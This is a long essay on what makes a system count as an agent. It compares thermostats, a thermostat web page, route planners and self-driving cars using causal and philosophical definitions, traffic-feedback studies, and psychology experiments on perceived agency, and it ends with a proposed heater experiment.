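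The second check gives a clearer answer. Suppose that every driver ignored the screen. A mouse would stop adjusting its choices once they stopped mattering, but the planner would go on changing its display with every edit to the map. So it wasn't changing the display to get the driver to her destination. Connecting the planner to a car doesn't change this, because it would still respond to edits after someone had disconnected the steering. The company behind the planner, however, would probably stop maintaining the maps if nobody used them.

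Rewiring a program does not by itself make it an agent under this definition. The thermostat and its web page both fail the definition, as do the phone planner and the driving planner. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about programs that learn by trial and error. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not one because nothing changes it after training. The Sokoban network described earlier would presumably fail for the same reason, even though researchers found plans inside it.

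This seems too strict. An animal that could never get used to goggles that swapped left and right would miss its food every time, but we wouldn't conclude that it had never wanted food. A thermostat also deals with many changes without a new rule. If someone replaces the heater with a weaker one, the thermostat leaves it on for longer.

The requirement can also be met by adding one line to the thermostat's program, which seems to change very little. The line swaps "on" and "off" if the room is colder after ten minutes of calling for heat. With the heater connected backward, the room falls from 19.4 to 18.9 degrees, the thermostat swaps, and sixteen minutes later the room reaches 20.5. This thermostat settles on opposite rules under the two kinds of wiring, just as the mouse settles on opposite sides under the two kinds of ice. If someone opens a window on a freezing day and the room cools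 despite the heater, the thermostat will wrongly swap and turn the heater off. One could object that it still follows a single, slightly longer rule, but the same might be true of the mouse.

### What the choice of variables decides

The causal definition also depends on what we include in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the diagram includes all three, their method classifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, building the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out only the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but its goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. They find all three answers reasonable.

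Another of their examples is close to the case of the obedient user. In some learning programs, a part called the critic estimates how much reward each possible action will bring, and another called the actor does whatever the critic rates highest. In a detailed diagram they find two agents, a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that aims at a high rating. In a coarser diagram they find one agent that is trying to get the reward. But if we include the critic and its estimates and don't treat the actor as an agent, the program doesn't seem to be trying to influence the world at all, which they consider a mistake. Similarly, if we looked only at the web page and treated its user as a piece of wire, we might wrongly conclude that nothing was trying to keep the room warm.

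They also consider systems whose decisions a human can override. A system that pursued a goal through a person would usually do better by anticipating when that person was likely to overrule it. The adviser who writes to drivers could do this by recommending a slower road that she expects a stubborn driver to accept. The web page, however, displays "heater on" at 19.4 degrees whether its user always obeys, never obeys or has gone home. This seems a good reason to deny that the page is using her to heat the room.

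Abel and colleagues build part of their case for frame-dependence on this work. They set four conditions for agency. Besides having a goal and adapting, which were discussed earlier, a system must have a boundary and be the source of its own actions. They argue that whether a system meets these last two conditions also depends on the observer's choices.

A bird that flaps its wings is the source of that action, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues say that to decide whether something is the source of an action, we have to choose which causes to consider. If our diagram contains only the page's display and the heater, the display looks like the source of the heating. If we add the user's decision between the two, she looks like the source and the display is just something she read.

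They illustrate the problem of drawing an agent's boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing with it, we might count the stick as part of how she acts and observes. Similarly, we can count a program's random number generator as inside or outside the agent, and the choice can affect which policy is best.

Abel and colleagues realize that readers may find this condition less troubling than the other three, because a different boundary seems to pick out a different thing. That seems true of the web page. Nobody has to choose a frame to accept that the page and its user control the temperature together, although the page alone does not. Disagreement about the source of an action is more serious, since two people could be talking about the same page. But even here the larger diagram is better, because it includes everything in the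 smaller one and explains why the heating stops when the user goes out.

### A player inside the world

Both machines have fairly obvious inputs and outputs, so it is easy to say where each one ends. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational action, introduces two characters to show what happens when the inputs and outputs are not obvious.

Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. She can alter herself, and she has no fixed inputs and outputs.

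The web page is much more like Alexei, because we can describe everything it does in terms of its text box and screen. Its user is like Emmy. She can follow the page's instructions, but she can also close the room's window, put on a sweater, or decide that 18 degrees is warm enough. Her body heat also warms the room a little. The thermostat falls between the two. It hangs in the room it heats, and a careless painter could ruin it, but its wiring gives it only one sensor and one switch, so for most purposes we can treat it like Alexei, as if it were outside the room.

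Emmy's situation also raises a problem about copies. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, so that whatever one decides, the other decides too. When the first robot considers the effects of its decision, should it include what the second one does? *Embedded Agency* notes that the answer may depend on where we draw the boundary around "yourself."

Route planners have this problem in a mild form. The planner on one phone is a small program whose display affects at most one car, so it has almost no effect on traffic. But a popular planner runs on many phones, and if they use the same data, they all display the same route to drivers who make the same request. The program's advice can therefore have a large effect on traffic.

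### Planners that measure the traffic they cause

The planner with five roads receives no information from the roads, but commercial planners do. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) says that the service uses current and past traffic to choose routes. Much of this information comes from its users. NDTV explains that phones in cars send their speed to the service, and if many phones on a street are moving slowly, the map shows that street in red. The advice therefore changes the traffic, which changes the phone data and, in turn, the advice. This is a closed loop, though it runs through thousands of drivers.

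Such a loop need not settle down. Suppose a hundred cars set out for the same town every 15 minutes, and each of two roads takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars on it. If 60 cars take the north road and 40 the south, the trips take 16 and 14 minutes. Every phone then recommends the south road to the next hundred drivers. If they all obey, the south road takes 20 minutes and the north road 10, so the next hundred all go north, and so on. If most drivers ignored the recommendation and only ten of the sixty switched from north to south, both roads would take 15 minutes.

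Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, showed that this can happen in a more realistic mathematical model. When routing apps are widely used, drivers in the model can keep switching between highways to shorten their trips, so congestion swings back and forth. As a remedy, they propose controlling how quickly travelers react to congestion. The gap between a thermostat's thresholds serves a similar purpose.

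Another simulation, in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), had a calmer result. Travel times on the alternative routes became equal once about 17 percent of motorists used an app. At that point no driver could save time by switching routes, although a different arrangement might still have been better for drivers as a whole. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes a worse outcome, in which some traffic gets stuck where it enters the network.

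In these cases, the whole system of planners, phones and cars meets the connection view's three conditions, yet when congestion swings between two highways, we don't say that the system wants it to. We can predict what each planner displays by assuming it wants to show the fastest route, but nothing in the system compares traffic as a whole with a target, as a thermostat compares the room with its setting. So meeting the three conditions is not enough to make a system an agent, even if it contains plenty of search.

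In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) measured how navigation advice affects traffic, using routes from real services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome and varied the share of drivers who followed a service from none to all, repeating each simulation ten times. They measured route diversity by counting the road segments that at least one vehicle used. When few drivers followed a service, this number rose very slightly. When all drivers did, it fell by about 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 4 to 7 percent in Milan and 10 to 14 percent in Rome, depending on the service.

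As more drivers followed the advice, carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic usually fell at first, but the benefit often shrank later. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps ended up 9 percent above the level with no advice. Even a service that chose each route partly to save fuel showed a similar pattern. A planner can aim for low emissions on each trip without achieving low emissions across the city, just as our hundred drivers each took the faster road and all arrived late.

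Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so that the routes would reflect typical traffic rather than the day's accidents or roadworks. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also meant that jams in the simulation could not affect the advice, so the results cover only the half of the loop in which advice affects traffic. The researchers also assume that each service picks the best route for the individual driver, because it cannot enforce or predict drivers' compliance. If so, real planners are like the web page in giving the same advice to obedient and disobedient users.

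The people who run a route planner can account for how its advice affects traffic. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* describes a Google Research experiment in ten large American cities, in which Google Maps steered some trips away from congested stretches of road that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The alternative routes took about as long, and driving speeds measurably improved. People at Google, rather than the planner itself, recognized that its advice was adding to the congestion and changed the program, much as the thermostat's designer would have changed it for a backward heater. By the causal definition, Google Maps and its engineers together form an agent, whether or not the program alone is one.

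### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

A planner that learns about traffic from phones can make a new kind of mistake. The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020) reported that Simon Weckert had pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin at walking pace. The phones were all reporting their positions to Google, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam in streets that had hardly any cars. NDTV cautioned that Weckert had released few details and could have faked his video, though the trick fits what is known about how the service measures traffic.

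The cart is like the candle under the thermostat's sensor. The service detects slow phones and infers slow cars from them. As Tom's Guide's *99 smartphones create virtual traffic jam in Google Maps hack* pointed out, it couldn't tell whether the people with the phones were in cars. We can predict what the map will show by ascribing to the service a false belief that the street is jammed. Ascribing a false belief is easier here than with the unmarked flood, because the service responded to something happening in the street, whereas the planner with five roads had received no information about the flood.

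The false belief can also affect the traffic itself. The Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* emphasizes that the imaginary jam can send real cars along another route. This may even keep the mistake from being corrected. A few cars driving freely down the street would be evidence that there was no jam, but drivers who follow the advice stay away, so their phones never provide that evidence. By contrast, when a candle under a thermostat causes a false reading, the thermostat's response doesn't keep anyone from removing the candle.

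If the map had only displayed the jam and no driver had looked at it, the same program would have made the same mistake, but it would have affected nobody. When drivers follow the service's directions, its belief becomes worth ascribing because we can use it to predict which streets will be empty, though the service is no more of a believer than before.

### Cars without drivers

A planner that steers a driverless car no longer needs anyone to follow its directions, but it may still need someone to start it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm uses this to argue that such machines don't act on their own. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) reports his view that we should think of humans and robots as collaborating, with the humans starting, supervising and managing what the robots do.

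List agrees that a self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination, but he compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. The car's agency depends on whether it makes choices once it is moving. This is a good reply to Nyholm's point about who starts the trip, but a weaker one to his point about supervision, because a passenger who can take the wheel at any moment still helps determine where the car goes.

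List's test for whether a system makes choices is whether it is clearly better to explain it as an agent choosing between alternatives than in some other way. Unlike Dennett, he treats a good explanation of this kind as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Thermostats and chess computers fail the test because we can explain them perfectly well without mentioning choice. He lists smart route planners alongside chess computers as examples of narrow AI. If the four-place planner displays A–B–D instead of A–C–B–D, the five travel times and the list of closures explain why. But to explain why a driverless car goes through a junction instead of stopping, we may have to mention what it took the other cars to be doing and where it was trying to go.

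On List's test, then, connecting a route planner to a car could indirectly change whether it counts as an agent. A program that has to get through real traffic needs to be far more complicated than one that only displays a route, and it may become too complicated to explain without treating it as an agent. List also says that any free will would belong to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, just as we ascribe choices to a person and not to her brain. So we could say that the whole car makes choices while denying that the phone or the car's computer does.

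List makes a similar comparison for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. He wrote in 2025 that many of them, like the waiting car, produce outputs only when prompted. At the other extreme, he imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Between the two are agents that use a language model to carry out tasks, and he cites the philosopher Frank Martela, who argues that these already have "functional free will." List doesn't settle whether any current system qualifies. He thinks the capacity to take initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. On this account, giving a language model tools would matter if it let the model pursue such objectives, but a model that could only switch a heater on and off when told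 to would have no more capacity for initiative than the web page with its obedient user.

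## What makes people see a simple object as an agent?

The argument from the thermostat web page starts from the judgment that the thermostat seems a little like an agent and the page doesn't. Psychologists have studied what prompts such judgments, though mostly with shapes on a screen, a furry object and simulated cars rather than thermostats.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed groups of undergraduate women a silent film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The researchers asked the first group, 34 women, to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and the one who described them geometrically still called the large triangle "he" near the end. Nineteen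 told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman, who hides in a house.

The researchers told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and the women largely agreed about the shapes' characters and motives. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection.

Heider and Simmel thought the door was a clue to how people arrive at such descriptions. The door never moves unless a shape is touching it, while the shapes often move alone. So when a shape and the door move together, viewers see the shape pushing or pulling the door. They expected that viewers would have seen the door pushing the triangle if the door had moved by itself elsewhere in the film and the triangle never had.

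A third group of 44 watched the film backward. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one scene, the small triangle and the disc moved behind the large triangle. Four viewers said the two were chasing the large triangle, which they described as a wrongdoer, a coward, timid or cautious. Five said the large triangle was leading the other two, and two of these viewers saw it as someone showing off a house he had built or wanted to rent out. The motion in that scene fitted either story, so viewers relied on how they had interpreted the rest of the film.

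This experiment doesn't isolate one cue. The shapes start moving by themselves, collide, flee and respond to one another, and the researchers made no comparison film in which the shapes only drifted. Many later researchers used the same film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out.

We can conclude little about a system from the fact that people see it as an agent. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone moved slightly between exposures. They didn't sense or compare anything and had nothing at stake, yet 33 of 34 viewers described them as alive. People can also fail to recognize an agent. Someone who saw only the routes that the adviser mails to drivers might think she was a program.

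This isn't much of a problem for Dennett either, since his test is how well the intentional stance predicts. The stance does help with this film. Heider and Simmel used a few "anthropomorphic" words in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too hard to follow. But the pattern they described came from the people who moved the cardboard. If someone had cut a second door in the house, the trapped triangle would have gone through it only if the filmmakers had decided to move it that way.

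### A detour that is no longer needed

Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this tendency to test whether one-year-olds expect a shape to reach its goal efficiently.

One group of infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. A control group saw the same jump without the barrier. Both groups then saw two scenes with no barrier. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped as before. Infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the now unnecessary jump, even though the movement was familiar. The control group looked equally long at both scenes.

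The two groups had seen the same movement, so the important difference was whether it was an efficient way to reach the large circle. The cue is therefore a path that suits the obstacles. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants take the intentional stance toward the small circle and judge whether its actions are rational.

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the result but thought it showed only that infants had ascribed a goal. When a target turns left and its pursuer does too, they argued, we don't need to suppose that the pursuer *believes* turning left will bring it closer. Most such adjustments follow automatically from perceiving the change, roughly as a thermostat adjusts a heater. They also objected that if infants attributed minds only to rational things, infants could never see anyone as irrational. They wondered what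 infants would make of a ball that jumped higher than it had to, or did playful flips on the way over.

In a reply, *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely's side called the criticism ill-founded and the proposed alternative an imprecise restatement of their own account. But the two sides soon looked closer on beliefs. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which builds on the same experiments, proposes that infants begin with explanations that mention no mental states. In its example, "to get to the other side" explains why the chicken crossed the road by the result of crossing, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's desire. On this account, children learn to give the second kind of explanation later, as an extension of the first. If so, one-year-olds are not yet taking the full intentional stance, which requires attributing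 beliefs and desires.

This cue favors the route planner over the thermostat, because the planner can find a way around a closed road. If people responded mainly to efficient rerouting, they should talk more readily about what the planner wants than about what the thermostat wants. But the infants watched something travel, while the phone planner's rerouting appears only as a few different letters on a screen. We would need something like the driving planner to make the rerouting visible as movement.

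### Working backward to a goal

Adults also seem to use efficiency to decide *which* goal something has. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it with animations of shapes moving through simple mazes. In the model, a shape has a goal and usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty. A step north, south, east or west adds 1 to the total, as does standing still, and a diagonal step adds √2, or about 1.41. Nothing more is added once the shape reaches its goal.

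We can apply these step lengths to the infants' circles. Suppose the large circle is four squares from the small one, and a barrier fills one square between them. The shortest way around takes two straight steps and two diagonal ones, for a total length of 4.83. Without the barrier, the straight path has a length of 4, so the same detour is 0.83 longer than necessary. The control group had seen this unnecessary detour from the beginning, so they had less reason to think that the small circle was trying to reach the large one.

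The model infers a goal by running the planning in reverse with Bayes' rule. Suppose a shape has one object to its north and another to its east, and it steps toward its goal with probability 0.6 and toward the other object with probability 0.1. If both goals are equally likely at first, one step north makes the northern goal 6 times as likely as the eastern one, or 86 percent probable. A second step north raises this to 97 percent.

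Now the shape turns and steps east. If its goal can't change, the northern goal is still 86 percent probable, and the turn looks like a mistake. If there is a one-in-four chance that it changes goals before each new step, the eastern goal becomes 71 percent probable. If it picks its goal again before every step, only the last step counts, and the eastern goal is 86 percent probable. Baker and colleagues compared models that differ in this way because people plainly allow for changes of mind. Their example is a woman who stops in the street and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have finished one errand and started the next.

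In three experiments, Baker and colleagues asked people to judge a shape's goal as it moved, to judge its earlier goals afterwards, and to predict what it would do next. They took the results as evidence that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and can use several notions of a goal. The cue is the same as in the infant study, but measured more finely. However, the researchers built their model on the assumption that the shape is pursuing something. They mention that it could be extended to cover how people decide whether a thing is an agent at all.

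People also find it hard to avoid seeing agents in displays like these. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work in which adults kept getting the impression that shapes had minds, even after researchers told them not to interpret the shapes that way.

### An object that answers

Infants also look where other people are looking. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) treats understanding what an action refers to as fundamentally different from understanding its goal. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether infants would follow the "gaze" of something that was neither a person nor an animal.

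They tested 83 twelve-month-olds and kept 80 in the analysis. Most of the infants faced a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. For some it had eyes, a nose and ears, and for others it had no face. For a minute it beeped and flashed a light. In the responsive groups, it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved. In the other groups that faced the object, each infant got the same amount and rate of beeping and flashing as an infant in a responsive group, but the timing did not depend on the infant's own behavior. Another group faced a responsive adult instead of the object.

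Then the object or the adult turned 45 degrees to one side. The score below is the number of times an infant looked to that side minus the number of looks to the other, averaged over the turns.

| What the infants faced | Infants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 15 | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 |
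| Unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 |

Infants followed the object's turn when it had a face, was responsive, or both, though having both added nothing measurable. When it had neither, their score did not differ reliably from zero. In earlier work, Johnson showed the same object to adults, who explained its turn in mental terms under the same three conditions, for instance by suggesting that it was looking around the room. When it had neither feature, most adults called it a brown thing that made noise and turned.

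The matched groups make this a good test of contingent response, because the unresponsive object was just as active as the responsive one. The unresponsive object resembles the thermostat that runs on a recording of last Tuesday's temperatures. Without live input, the faceless object no longer seemed to have a gaze, as the connection view predicts. But the object with a face still did, so live input is only one way to seem like an agent.

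Two other differences between the groups complicate the result. First, the infants had seen the object behave differently with someone else. Before the minute began, an assistant greeted the object. In the responsive groups it turned to her, beeped when she spoke and flashed when she waved, while in the others it sat still and silent. Beier and Carey (2013) later concluded that infants detect agents by separate mechanisms when they watch an exchange and when they take part in one, so either watching or taking part may have produced the result. Second, the experimenters worked the object by remote control. A person reacting to the infant presumably controlled the responsive object, while the unresponsive one followed a timetable, so the two differed in more than their input.

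Comparing our two machines also poses a problem for the connection view. Johnson and colleagues counted a reaction as responsive if it came within a second. The web page responds almost as soon as a visitor types, whereas a thermostat may do nothing for several minutes after someone opens a window. If people saw agency in quick responses to the observer, the page and the phone planner should seem more like agents than the thermostat. Perhaps adults have used so many screens that a prompt response no longer impresses them. Or perhaps they care more about what a machine responds to than how quickly it responds.

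### Wolves and sheep

In a chase, an object responds to another object rather than to the person watching. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, showed people a crowd of moving discs and asked whether one of them, the "wolf," was chasing another, the "sheep." They varied how far the wolf could stray from the direct line to the sheep. A wolf 30 degrees off this line still approaches at 87 percent of its speed, and one 60 degrees off approaches at half its speed. People spotted the chase easily when the wolf stayed close to the line and did worse when it could stray far.

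The wolves in such experiments are usually very simple. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* describes the usual program as "heat-seeking." Such a program steers toward the sheep's current position, without comparing paths or predicting where it will go next. It is a controller, like a thermostat, yet people see it as chasing. So a thing can look as though it wants something even if it does no searching and exists only on a screen.

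An object may not even need to approach its target to seem like an agent. Bownds (2010), in *wolfpack effect*, describes a later experiment with small dart shapes, in which people again had to detect a chase. In one condition, all the darts kept pointing at a green square whichever way they moved, which made them look like a pack hunting it. The comparison conditions used darts that pointed at right angles to the square, darts that pointed the way they were going, and discs that didn't point anywhere. The cue is the direction a thing faces, much as it was for the infants who followed the furry object's turn. A thermostat doesn't face anything, so whatever makes it seem like an agent must be something else.

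### A car that steers itself

The closest thing to a test of output connection is a driving-simulator experiment. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to one of three simulated cars. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could steer itself and control its speed when they pressed buttons on the wheel. The third group had the same self-driving car, but with a female name, Iris, and a recorded human voice.

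After about six minutes of driving, participants rated from 0 to 10 how intelligent the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan routes. The first row of the table gives the average of these four ratings. In the other rows, zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car with name and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
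| Rating of mental abilities, 0 to 10 | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust that participants reported | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm during a crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Self-driving raised the rating by 3.23 points, and the name and voice added another 1.44. Only the first increase matters for the connection view, because self-driving includes control of the car. But the ordinary car didn't compute a steering angle at all, so self-driving added both a program and control, and we can't tell how much of the 3.23 points came from each.

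Another difficulty is that a high score may reflect the car's actual abilities rather than show that anyone saw it as an agent. A self-driving car does register the road and anticipate what is coming, at least in the simulation. None of the questions is about what the car wants. One is about how well it can plan a route, and on that question a phone planner would score higher than any thermostat. The scale would therefore probably rank the planner above the thermostat, which is the opposite of their order in ordinary talk.

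The second step is a cleaner test of human likeness, since the two self-driving cars had the same controls. The voice followed nearly the same script an experimenter read aloud to the other group, and it played at fixed points on the course, so it was no more responsive than the experimenter. However, a car that announces what is about to happen naturally seems better at anticipating it, so part of the 1.44 points may come from the car appearing to have the information, rather than from its human voice.

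On the second course, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues measured changes in heart rate and had 42 students watch videos and rate how startled each participant looked. People in the plain self-driving car were no calmer than those who had driven themselves, although they had said they trusted their car more. People whose self-driving car had a voice and the name Iris were calmer than both groups. They also blamed their car less for the crash than people in the plain self-driving car did. The other driver was clearly at fault, and the researchers suggest that people blame a driver less for such a crash when they think the driver is thoughtful.

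### Photographs of a robot

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked about Dennett's stances more directly in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* They showed 106 people sequences of three photographs of iCub, a robot the size of a small child, doing things such as handling objects on a table. Below each sequence were two descriptions, one in terms of the robot's mechanism and one in terms of what it wanted or thought. Participants moved a slider toward whichever they found more plausible. The average rating was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

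This suits the question better than asking how smart a machine is, but moving the slider toward one description moves it away from the other. On Dennett's account the two descriptions don't conflict, so someone could think both were good descriptions of a thermostat. iCub's childlike shape may also have encouraged the mental descriptions. We can't tell from the study by how much, because participants did not see an industrial arm doing the same things.

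### The missing experiment

None of these experiments keeps a program the same while changing only its connection to the world. Johnson's matched groups come close for input, and the simulated cars for output. We could improve the car experiment by adding a car that runs the same steering program but displays its instructions to a human driver. Participants would have to ride as passengers in every car, since steering may change how they judge it.

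A room with a heater would be simpler and would test the thermostat itself. A box on the wall runs the two-threshold program and shows "heater on" or "heater off" on a small screen. The experiment has four groups of participants.

| | Box reads a sensor | Assistant types in the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Box switches the heater | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Assistant switches the heater as the screen directs | Group 3 | Group 4 |

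Group 1 has a thermostat, and group 4 has the web page and a user who follows its instructions. The assistant types and switches promptly so that the room warms and cools the same way for everyone. She is also present in group 1, with nothing to do, so that the groups don't differ in whether another person is in the room. The researchers never call the box a thermostat or a web page, because people already have habits in how they talk about both.

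Halfway through, each participant opens a window and predicts what the heater will do. They then rate how natural it is to say that the box wants the room warm and, separately, that it thinks the room is cold. The example of the once-a-day heating controller suggested that the loop matters more for desires than for beliefs. If so, the type of connection should affect the "wants" rating more than the "thinks" rating.

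A fifth group would see a heater that repeats its switching from an earlier session, as the unresponsive furry object repeated its beeps. This heater would be just as active but would not respond to the window. A second set of five groups could use a box that compares many possible heating schedules and picks the cheapest, to test whether search makes people more likely to see the box as an agent once it controls the heater.

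If connection mattered as much as the name and voice did in the simulator, the experiment would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups. If it mattered half as much, each group would need about 150.

If the connection view is right about what makes an object seem like an agent, group 1 should give the highest ratings, even though all four groups can predict the heater equally well. If ratings instead depend on how well people can predict the heater, the four groups should give the same ratings and only the fifth should differ. Researchers could also compare the ratings with the formal scores for goal-directedness. If group 1 rated the box no more like an agent than group 4 did, the second step of the web page argument would fail, because people would be responding to the familiar thermostat on the wall and not to its wiring.
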